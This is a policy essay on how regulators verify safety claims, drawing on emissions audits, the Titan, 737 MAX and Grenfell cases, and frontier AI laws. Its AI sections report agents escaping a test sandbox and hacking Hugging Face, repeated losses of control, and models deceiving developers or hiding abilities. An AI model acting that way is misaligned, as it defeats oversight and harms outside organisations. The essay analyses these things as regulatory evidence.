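In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

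The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise measurements at some of these too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of the factories as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the surprise readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with about a fifth of the surprise readings. An auditor who invents a figure has reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously good.

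Across all pollutants, about 56 per cent of the repeat readings met the standard, while auditors reported a share of about 85 per cent. The 29-percentage-point gap is the rate of false passes. If auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, they passed about two-thirds of those that should have failed (28.8 of 44.3 percentage points). In that case, a passing report should have raised the board's confidence that a reading met the standard from 56 to only about 66 per cent.

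The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent, from 29 percentage points to about 5. At that rate, a passing report would raise the board's confidence from 56 to about 91 per cent. Some cheating continued, since 39 per cent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They reported higher pollution at factories in the new system, where the factory did not choose and pay its auditor. Because the same firms reported more truthfully under the new system, it is unlikely that the system just attracted more honest auditors.

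About six months after the last audit, factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues point out that the board reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these factories had the most to lose from an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories that filed audits. If the board had never punished anyone, more accurate reports would have given factories little reason to clean up.

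The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more can still invent readings if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeat measurements help less if factories can still choose a lenient auditor. The new system cost nearly twice as much per audit, not counting the repeat measurements. The experiment covered mainly one industry in one state.

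The results mean that a third party's report can be little more reliable than the company's own declaration if the company chooses and pays the third party. The same doubt applies to outside organisations that AI developers pay to test their models. A regulator with a small budget might do better to accept declarations and repeat a random fifth of the manufacturers' measurements than to make every company hire an auditor. The experiment did not test that arrangement, but the repeat measurements would give companies a reason to be accurate if the regulator punished those whose figures were wrong.

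### Failures too rare to count

All these studies measured faults common enough to appear in a few hundred checks. Catastrophic failures can be thousands of times rarer, so even a survey that found no faults would reveal little about them. If all 120 electrical goods had passed, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 2.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

It is harder still to show that one system prevents more disasters than another. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 products cause a disaster under declarations and 1 in 10,000 under certification. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study would need roughly

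(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0002 + 0.0001) / (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

products under each system. That might be possible for phone chargers, but the world does not have 235,000 designs of airliner or nuclear reactor.

Yet a difference this small could decide which system is better. If each disaster costs $10 billion, reducing the risk by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1 million per product on average, which may be far more than the certifier charges. Trade figures would show the savings from declarations within a few years, but the extra disasters might not happen for decades.

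Common faults are still some guide to rare ones. A company whose heater fails a standard overheating test gives the regulator reason to doubt its claims that are harder to test. But a company that passes every standard test may still have missed a rare failure, because those tests mostly cover faults engineers already know about. Bad records alone are weaker evidence of danger, as the light-sport assessment showed. For the rarest failures, regulators have to rely mainly on engineering analysis and detailed investigations of the few disasters that have happened.

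## What happened when untested or selectively tested claims failed?

Disaster investigators can see evidence that a survey of products on sale would not collect, such as internal emails, factory offcuts and manufacturers' unpublished test results. After three recent disasters, official inquiries established what the manufacturer had claimed, what evidence it had, who could have asked for that evidence, and what would have exposed the fault. Nobody outside the company had certified the submersible Titan. The Boeing 737 MAX and the cladding on Grenfell Tower had certificates, but these were based partly on what the manufacturers had told the certifiers. All three cases were chosen because the claims failed, so they can't show how often such claims are false.

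### The Titan's depth limit

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded about 3,350 metres down in the North Atlantic, on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. OceanGate, an American company, had designed and built it, set its depth limit at 4,000 metres, and sold seats for up to $250,000. OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, was the pilot.

OceanGate both built and operated the submersible, so its passengers were the only people outside the company in a position to question the depth claim before a dive relied on it. No regulator approved the 4,000-metre limit, and the investigations do not describe any regulator examining it.

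The Titan's pressure hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. Deep-diving submersibles normally use a sphere of steel or titanium, which spreads the pressure evenly. A carbon-fibre cylinder has more usable space and is lighter, which makes it cheaper to transport and launch. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible implosion and loss of life* (2026) found no other carbon-fibre submersible that had carried people to such depths, so OceanGate could not rely on anyone else's experience.

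### What OceanGate knew about the hull

Most of the evidence for the limit came from calculations. The predicted implosion depth for the final hull's cylinder was about 7,500 metres, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). But the calculations assumed a perfect shape and perfectly aligned fibres. The contractor who did the structural analysis told OceanGate to measure the strength of the material it was making. Company documents indicate that it never did.

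One-third-scale models did much worse in tests than calculations had predicted. The predicted implosion depth for an earlier OceanGate hull was about 13,200 metres, but a model imploded at about 4,200. In 2020 OceanGate tested two models of a new design. The National Transportation Safety Board reports that one imploded at 2,800 metres and that OceanGate stopped the test of the other at 2,500 because it was about to fail. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reports that they failed at 3,000 and 3,300 metres. By either account, neither model could have withstood the pressure at the Titanic, which lies at about 3,800 metres. The layers of carbon fibre had wrinkled during manufacture, which weakened them.

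OceanGate and its contractor plausibly blamed the models' small diameter for making the wrinkling worse than it would be in a full-size hull. If they were right, the tests didn't show that the full-size hull would fail, but they didn't support the depth limit either. OceanGate then changed the manufacturing method, curing the cylinder in five layers to reduce the wrinkles. To save money, it did not build a model to check that this worked. The full-size cylinder wrinkled too. Before adding the next layer, OceanGate ground the raised areas flat, which cut through some of the fibres.

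In early 2021 OceanGate tested the finished hull four times in a pressure chamber, at the equivalent of up to 4,200 metres. This was evidence that the hull could reach the Titanic, and it later did so 13 times. But an international standard for testing submersibles calls for 1.25 times the maximum working pressure, or about 5,000 metres for a submersible with a 4,000-metre limit. OceanGate tested to only 1.05 times its limit. According to its contractor's analysis, testing at higher pressure could have deformed the titanium dome around the window, so the standard test might have damaged the submersible.

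The tests also couldn't show how long the hull would last. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says that normal engineering practice would be to put full-scale models through hundreds or possibly thousands of pressure cycles with nobody on board. Four chamber tests and 13 dives succeeded. Even if the risk was the same each time, those 17 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 16 per cent per dive, at 95 per cent confidence. Each dive could damage the hull further, so the risk was probably rising, even though each safe return may have made the next dive look safer.

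After the disaster, Canadian investigators tested a ring that the builders had trimmed from the end of the cylinder. It was about three times as strong as it needed to be lengthwise, but its strength around the circumference was only 1.11 times the load, below the safety factor of 1.25 that OceanGate had adopted. The investigators also estimated how much of its life the cylinder had used before the last dive. A flawless cylinder would have used less than 0.00001 per cent, but this one could have used more than 82 per cent if its strength matched the lowest that American investigators had measured in another offcut.

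At the highest measured strength, the cylinder should have survived, and the offcuts may not represent the whole hull, so the tests don't prove that the hull was bound to fail. But OceanGate could have run similar tests in 2021, on material it was cutting off anyway, and learned that its calculations assumed a much better hull than the one it had built.

### The window

The claim about the window was even less well supported. The window's manufacturer rated it to about 649 metres, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, or 1,000 metres, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The rating was low because OceanGate had asked for an unusual shape that nobody had studied thoroughly. The manufacturer said the window needed more testing and recommended that OceanGate also buy a standard one certified for 4,000 metres. To save money, OceanGate did neither. An engineering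 firm then warned that repeated dives to the Titanic could make the window fail.

But the window probably did not cause the disaster. The metal ring that held it was bent in a way that suggests the window blew outwards when the hull collapsed behind it. Windows of this design had also survived 13 dives to almost six times the lower of the two ratings. OceanGate had no good reason to trust the window, even though it seems to have held.

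### A warning that had to come hours early

When the contractor asked how repeated dives would weaken the hull, OceanGate replied that its monitoring system would detect damage in real time. The hull's safety now depended on whether that system worked as claimed, which the company had not properly tested either.

The system used acoustic sensors to detect breaking carbon fibres, and counted each sound above a set level as a "hit". According to a former director of engineering, 30 hits in one dive produced a yellow warning on the pilot's screen and 50 produced a red one, which required the pilot to abandon the dive. There was no audible alarm. Surfacing from the depth of the Titanic and getting everyone out could take three and a half hours, so a useful warning had to come at least that long before the hull failed.

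To show that the system could do this, OceanGate would have had to crush several hulls of the final design and record how long before each collapse the warning came. It never tested a full-size hull, or any five-layer hull, to destruction. It based the warning levels on scale models and an earlier hull, which it had built differently and which had different flaws.

On 15 July 2022, as the Titan was surfacing from a dive to the wreck, people inside it and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that layers of the hull had probably started to separate. On later dives the acoustic system picked up some activity, but never enough to trigger an alert.

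Another set of sensors, which measured how much the hull deformed, recorded the evidence of damage. On a dive four days later, the deformation at one sensor rose almost twice as steeply with depth over the first few hundred metres as over the whole dive. On a dive the previous summer, it had risen only about a fifth more steeply. OceanGate had these data but plotted them against time, which made dives hard to compare. American investigators saw the change when they plotted the data against depth.

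OceanGate made three more deep dives that summer without thoroughly inspecting the hull. It left the Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter, then towed it across the open ocean. The hull imploded on its next deep dive.

The implosion destroyed the data from that dive, so nobody knows what the pilot's screen showed. About five seconds before the hull failed, the support ship received a message that the crew had dropped two weights. American investigators consider this the standard way to slow the descent at that depth, while Canadian investigators say it was earlier than usual and they don't know the reason. Either way, the warning system did not get the crew to the surface in time.

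### Who could have asked for the evidence?

The most obvious candidates were the classification societies, private bodies that set technical rules for ships and certify those that comply. OceanGate planned to have the Titan certified by one but gave up in 2018. An industry colleague recalled Rush telling him that certification was "too expensive". In public, the company argued that approval of new designs could take years, and that an annual inspection could not show whether a crew followed its procedures. Both arguments have some force, especially since classification societies do not generally approve carbon-fibre hulls. But the Titan failed because of its hull, which classification would have examined. The nine other submersibles that the National Transportation Safety Board lists as able to reach 4,000 metres all followed a classification society's rules or a military standard.

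In April 2019 OceanGate asked Lloyd's Register, a classification society, to witness a 4,000-metre dive by the earlier hull and confirm in writing that it took place. A surveyor attended, but Canadian investigators found no sign that the society ever issued the statement. In May OceanGate found a crack in that hull. The statement would have confirmed only that the dive happened, but a passenger who saw the society's name on it might easily have taken it as evidence that the next dive would be safe.

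Some people asked questions but could not make the company answer. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of operations reported visible flaws in offcuts from the first hull and asked for a full inspection before anyone dived in it. The company fired him. Soon afterwards, members of an industry committee drafted a letter to Rush expressing "unanimous concern" and recommending tests under a classification society's review. They never formally sent it, but the chair told him what was in it.

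The dismissed director also complained to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation reported in August 2025 that OSHA had missed an opportunity by not investigating promptly, and that early action might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its plans.

American law already required the Coast Guard to inspect submersibles carrying paying passengers. OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists", did not register the Titan in any country and did not arrange an inspection. When it asked about registering the earlier hull in the Bahamas, the authorities there said the hull would need classification, and OceanGate did not pursue the application.

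Transport Canada knew that the Titan was operating from St John's, Newfoundland, but never inspected it. Officials treated it as part of the cargo of its Canadian support ship and were unsure whether it legally counted as a vessel. The department had a 2005 policy requiring classification for passenger submersibles on domestic voyages, but few of its staff knew about it.

In July 2021 an observer from Canada's fisheries department joined an OceanGate expedition and reported that no regulator had approved the Titan, that it was made of an unusual material, and that OceanGate had no insurance. The report contained much of what Transport Canada needed to know, but did not reach it. Meanwhile, other departments let OceanGate import the Titan temporarily and approved an application for scientific research. A government briefing note wrongly stated that the Titan was registered in the United States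 and had already taken people to the Titanic in 2018 and 2019. By 2023 OceanGate had dealt with several public bodies, but none of their approvals concerned the strength of the hull.

A harsher penalty for false claims might have made little difference. Rush risked his own life, which suggests that he sincerely believed the hull was safe, and a fine does little to correct that kind of error. His belief does not excuse what he told others. The Marine Board of Investigation found that he had misrepresented the Titan as indestructible based on unconfirmed safety margins, giving passengers and regulators a false sense of safety. According to The Jerusalem Post, the board would have recommended a criminal referral if Rush had survived.

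### What the investigators recommended

In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board asked the Coast Guard to set up an expert panel on submersibles, write regulations based on the panel's findings, and update its 1993 guidance. It also asked the Coast Guard to propose that the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, make its 2001 guidelines for passenger submersibles mandatory. Those guidelines call for submersibles to meet the requirements of a classification society or the country where they are registered. The Coast Guard's own board called for mandatory independent certification, according to The Jerusalem Post.

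The Transportation Safety Board of Canada issued six recommendations in 2026, all addressed to Transport Canada:

- Define criteria for deciding which Canadian commercial vessels without certificates need more oversight.
- Do the same for commercial vessels that are not registered or that port inspections miss.
- Obtain information about commercial vessels from other government departments.
- Press the IMO to make its guidelines binding.
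- Require submersibles that carry people to follow those guidelines if they are registered in Canada, work with a Canadian support ship, or operate in Canadian waters or the country's wider economic zone.
- Ensure that companies working together on a ship agree in writing on how they will manage safety.

The Titanic lies outside Canada's economic zone, so without the condition about support ships, a rule that covered only Canadian waters would not have applied to the Titan's last dive. The recommendations on oversight cover much more than submersibles. Canada's registered commercial and other domestic fleet has some 55,000 vessels, and about 75 per cent of them can operate without a certificate. Transport Canada can't inspect them all, so it needs a way to find the few whose owners are making dangerous claims.

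In April 2026 Transport Canada published a bulletin on its requirements for passenger submersibles, including a new duty to report dives. The board welcomed this but pointed out that such bulletins are not enforceable. A company like OceanGate could therefore still decline to follow them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Titan, the Boeing 737 MAX went through one of the world's most demanding certification systems. The FAA approved it in March 2017. One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor activated a flight-control function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control.

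Boeing had claimed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS fault. This was more plausible for the original design, in which MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees and needed two different kinds of sensor reading to activate. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the need for one of the two readings, so a single faulty sensor could now activate it by mistake.

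The FAA had the legal power to demand every document and the engineers to understand them, but it had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees. After the crashes, the FAA set up an international panel, which reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about the change to MCAS. Those officials were responsible for training requirements.

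Boeing also had evidence against its assumption about pilots. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator once took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result catastrophic. US accident investigators found that when Boeing tested pilots' reactions, it did not simulate the false sensor reading itself, which would also have set off several alarms. A test with ordinary airline pilots, a false reading and the resulting alarms would probably have exposed the problem before the aircraft entered service.

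The certification of MCAS therefore rested largely on Boeing's own work, even where Boeing employees signed on the government's behalf. Delegation lets the regulator draw on people who know the aircraft well, but it doesn't provide an independent assessment.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of airliners must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. It also may not delegate certain decisions about critical new design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond, the kind of assumption that failed in the MAX.

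Boeing kept much of its delegated authority, which the FAA renewed for three years in 2025. Approving a design is separate from issuing the certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began returning some of this work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's staff. However, checking finished aircraft would not have caught the problem with MCAS, because the system worked as Boeing had designed it.

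### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire in a flat in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a plastic core, made by Arconic, over combustible insulation, mostly from Celotex with a small amount from Kingspan. In its final report, published in September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold these products.

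All three companies had test results but were selective about which ones they used and how they described them. Arconic sold its panels in a flat form that builders riveted to the wall and in a folded form called a cassette. It had known since 2005 that the cassettes performed much worse in fire. It did not give that result to the British Board of Agrément, a private body that certifies building products. In 2008 the Board issued a certificate covering both forms. The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower used cassettes.

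Celotex's insulation failed a large-scale fire test in early 2014. It passed a second test that May, after the company added fire-resistant boards to the test wall at critical points. The test report did not mention the boards, and the inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, was complicit. Kingspan relied for years on a successful test from 2005, although it had since changed the product and walls containing the new version had failed badly in later tests.

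Certificates then repeated these claims. Local Authority Building Control, which represents the building inspectors employed by councils, issued its own certificates for insulation products, and the inquiry found that it had failed to scrutinise what the manufacturers told it. If the certifier took its facts from the manufacturer, its certificate added no independent evidence, though an architect might have counted it as a third source alongside a matching brochure and test report. The certificate could also be more persuasive than the brochure because it came from a body that seemed to have checked the claims, as with PIP's breast implants.

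A certifier could have discovered most of this without another fire test by asking each manufacturer for records of every fire test of the product, including failed tests and tests stopped early. The request should also have covered exactly what was tested and any later changes to the product. Complete answers from Arconic and Kingspan would have revealed the problem. For Celotex, the certifier would also have needed photographs or drawings of the test wall, because the official report was incomplete.

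The inquiry recommended a similar remedy, in which certificates would include copies of all the test results that support them and manufacturers would have to give a new construction regulator each product's full testing history. Manufacturers would also have to give anyone who asks the test results behind their claims about fire. These rules would make it much harder for a company to show only its successes, although it could still hide a test unless it had to register each one beforehand.

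The inquiry also wanted the new regulator to issue the certificates itself. In February 2025 the British government accepted most of the recommendations but rejected this one, because a regulator that certified products would have a conflict of interest in policing them. At the same time, it proposed extending safety rules to the roughly two-thirds of construction products they did not cover, and overseeing testing and certification bodies more strictly. Those proposals would need new legislation.

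The government's objection is reasonable, since officials may be slow to admit that a product they certified is dangerous. But private certifiers also have a conflict of interest, because manufacturers choose and pay them, as factories did with their auditors in Gujarat. Full disclosure of test results would let architects, insurers and competitors check a certifier's work, whether that certifier is public or private.

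## What must frontier AI developers show, and to whom?

Frontier AI developers already publish detailed safety claims about their models. California law now holds the largest developers to those claims, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the evidence. The European Union gives its regulator much stronger rights to see evidence and run tests. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements, although Congress is considering bills that would require more.

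### What developers declare

Developers make their claims in three kinds of document. In its safety framework, a developer describes the dangers it tests for (such as help with biological weapons), the results that would count as dangerous, and the safeguards it will then apply. In a system card, it reports one model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Some developers, including Anthropic, also publish risk reports arguing that the risk remaining after all safeguards is low enough to accept.

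In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), an article in Fortune. OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards on such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI made a typical claim, saying that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities".

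As evidence, OpenAI cited proxy evaluations, which test something that is easier to measure than autonomy and should go along with it. It also said that its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group, agreed with the conclusion. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was still developing better tests.

This is more informative than the drone maker's bare figure for wind speed, because OpenAI named the model and described its evidence. But a model may fail to demonstrate an ability because it lacks it or because the tests are bad at revealing it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI could not rule out the second explanation, since its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

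OpenAI also set the threshold, chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it decided how to read that wording. Developers usually work this way, although they sometimes ask external evaluators to run some of the tests. Their excuse is reasonable, because there is no agreed test for long-range autonomy that a certifier could use. But the drone company has less discretion than they do, because it can't redefine the units, such as metres, used to measure its product's performance.

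### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The online archive AGORA has a copy of the act (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

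A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The act covers "catastrophic" risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. But the act doesn't set those thresholds or require any particular test. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

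Because the developer must keep its promises, it has a reason to promise less. A commitment to run specific tests before every release is easier to breach than a commitment to "appropriate" testing. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But publication puts some pressure on developers, since customers, journalists and rivals can compare frameworks and notice when a promise disappears.

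When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent, if any, outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. For models it uses internally, it must send a summary of any risk assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from public-records requests.

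The public therefore sees summaries, from which the company may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But the act doesn't require any agency to review the test results behind a system card, and it sets no deadline for producing them. The attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation, but that is slower and more adversarial than the 15-day request that EPA can send to a car maker.

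The act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A careless claim would fail the second condition even if the company sincerely believed it, so developers have some reason to test before making claims.

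The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The smallest company that counts as large takes in about $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, even if the state were certain to catch a false statement, a fine of that size would deter it only if the statement was worth less than $1 million to the company. Damage to the company's reputation may well deter false statements more than the fine does.

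An earlier, stricter draft of California's law required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The date was chosen to give the young AI-auditing industry time to grow. The audits would have checked whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, but not whether those protocols were any good. The enacted text has no audit requirement. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, other late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the exemption for good-faith statements and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

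They also removed contractors from the act's whistleblower protection, so a contractor who reports a problem would have to rely on other laws. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents are still protected from retaliation if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. Such reports could expose evidence that a company would leave out of its system card, much as OceanGate's director of operations tried to expose the flaws in the Titan's hull.

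### Enforcement in California

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, another advocacy group, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

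Neither side has an easy case. The good-faith exemption covers statements but not the separate violation of failing to follow the framework, so OpenAI's honesty would not settle the matter. A court would have to decide what the framework required and, if OpenAI's reading was correct, whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI holds the best evidence on the model's autonomy. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and Nolan described the complaint as a possible precedent, not a finding that OpenAI had broken the law.

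A more serious event occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that SB 53's reporting rules did not apply. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident.

The definitions in the act help to explain the gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm:

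- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

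A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion can easily fall outside all four. The developer is also the first to judge whether an event qualifies, although members of the public can submit reports. An aviation regulator that heard only about fatal crashes would likewise learn nothing from near misses.

In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the act, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that disabled the developer's own monitoring, because no outside organisation would be the victim. However, OpenAI also asked for stronger protection of internal security controls.

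The state's largest case so far relies on older and broader laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and the other for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

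Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

In its suit, the state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 per defendant, though a court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more.

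The investigation gave the state more direct access to the evidence than SB 53 had. Bonta's office learned of the 80 cases because it asked. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions". If that is right, the power to demand a file would have been more useful with a fixed deadline and a penalty for missing it.

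Other states have also used their general powers. In August, Iowa's attorney general joined a multi-state letter to OpenAI about the break-in (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, OpenAI would face outside oversight that no Florida statute on frontier models had set up, and the judge would have to decide what the overseer should examine.

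### New York, Illinois and two California bills on auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and may not make false statements about it. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

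A financial regulator may be better suited to this work than an emergency service because it is used to examining companies' records. But shorter deadlines and a specialist office don't by themselves ensure that an outsider sees the test results. As in California, the developer first publishes its own account, and officials examine the evidence behind it if they have a reason to.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, two years earlier than California's abandoned draft would have. An auditor who reads non-public records could find that a company skipped a test or left out a bad result, which a reader of the system card could not. But if the auditor checks only whether the company complied with its own framework, a company with a weak framework could still pass, as it could have under California's draft.

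Two California bills, as drafted in 2025, dealt with the people who check AI developers. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, who would then have received some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. It would not have required any developer to undergo an audit, but it would have made dishonest auditors easier to exclude.

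### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives a public authority much better access to the evidence. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

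They must also keep technical documentation about how they trained and tested each model, and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. This documentation is a technical file in the ordinary sense, so European regulation is on at least the second rung of the ladder. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, so outsiders can't normally read the file.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on the market, a report on that model's risks and safeguards. They also agree to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Developers still set many of their own thresholds, but they have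 to justify them to the AI Office, which can ask for more. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, must still meet the act's requirements and show how they do so.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, including by supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California.

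The powers are only a few months old, and the AI Office could still receive a long report about each model and read only the summary. The value of the Commission's right to run its own tests also depends on its staff, computers and ability to design a test the developer hasn't already prepared for.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order on advanced AI security told federal agencies to set up a voluntary testing arrangement. Under it, developers can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

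Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued later that month that it amounted to licensing anyway. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, over security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then seemed to be available to only a few American companies, at the government's request. Ball favoured letting companies such as OpenAI release models more widely, and his post carries a disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's views.

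Whether he was right depends on what would have happened to a company that refused. The Fable case supports him, because a company that loses public access to its product because the government objects is not really volunteering. The GPT-5.6 case is weaker evidence, since a company may agree to a request for its own reasons. The order's disclaimer doesn't settle the question, because it limits only what the order authorises, not what officials can achieve by other means.

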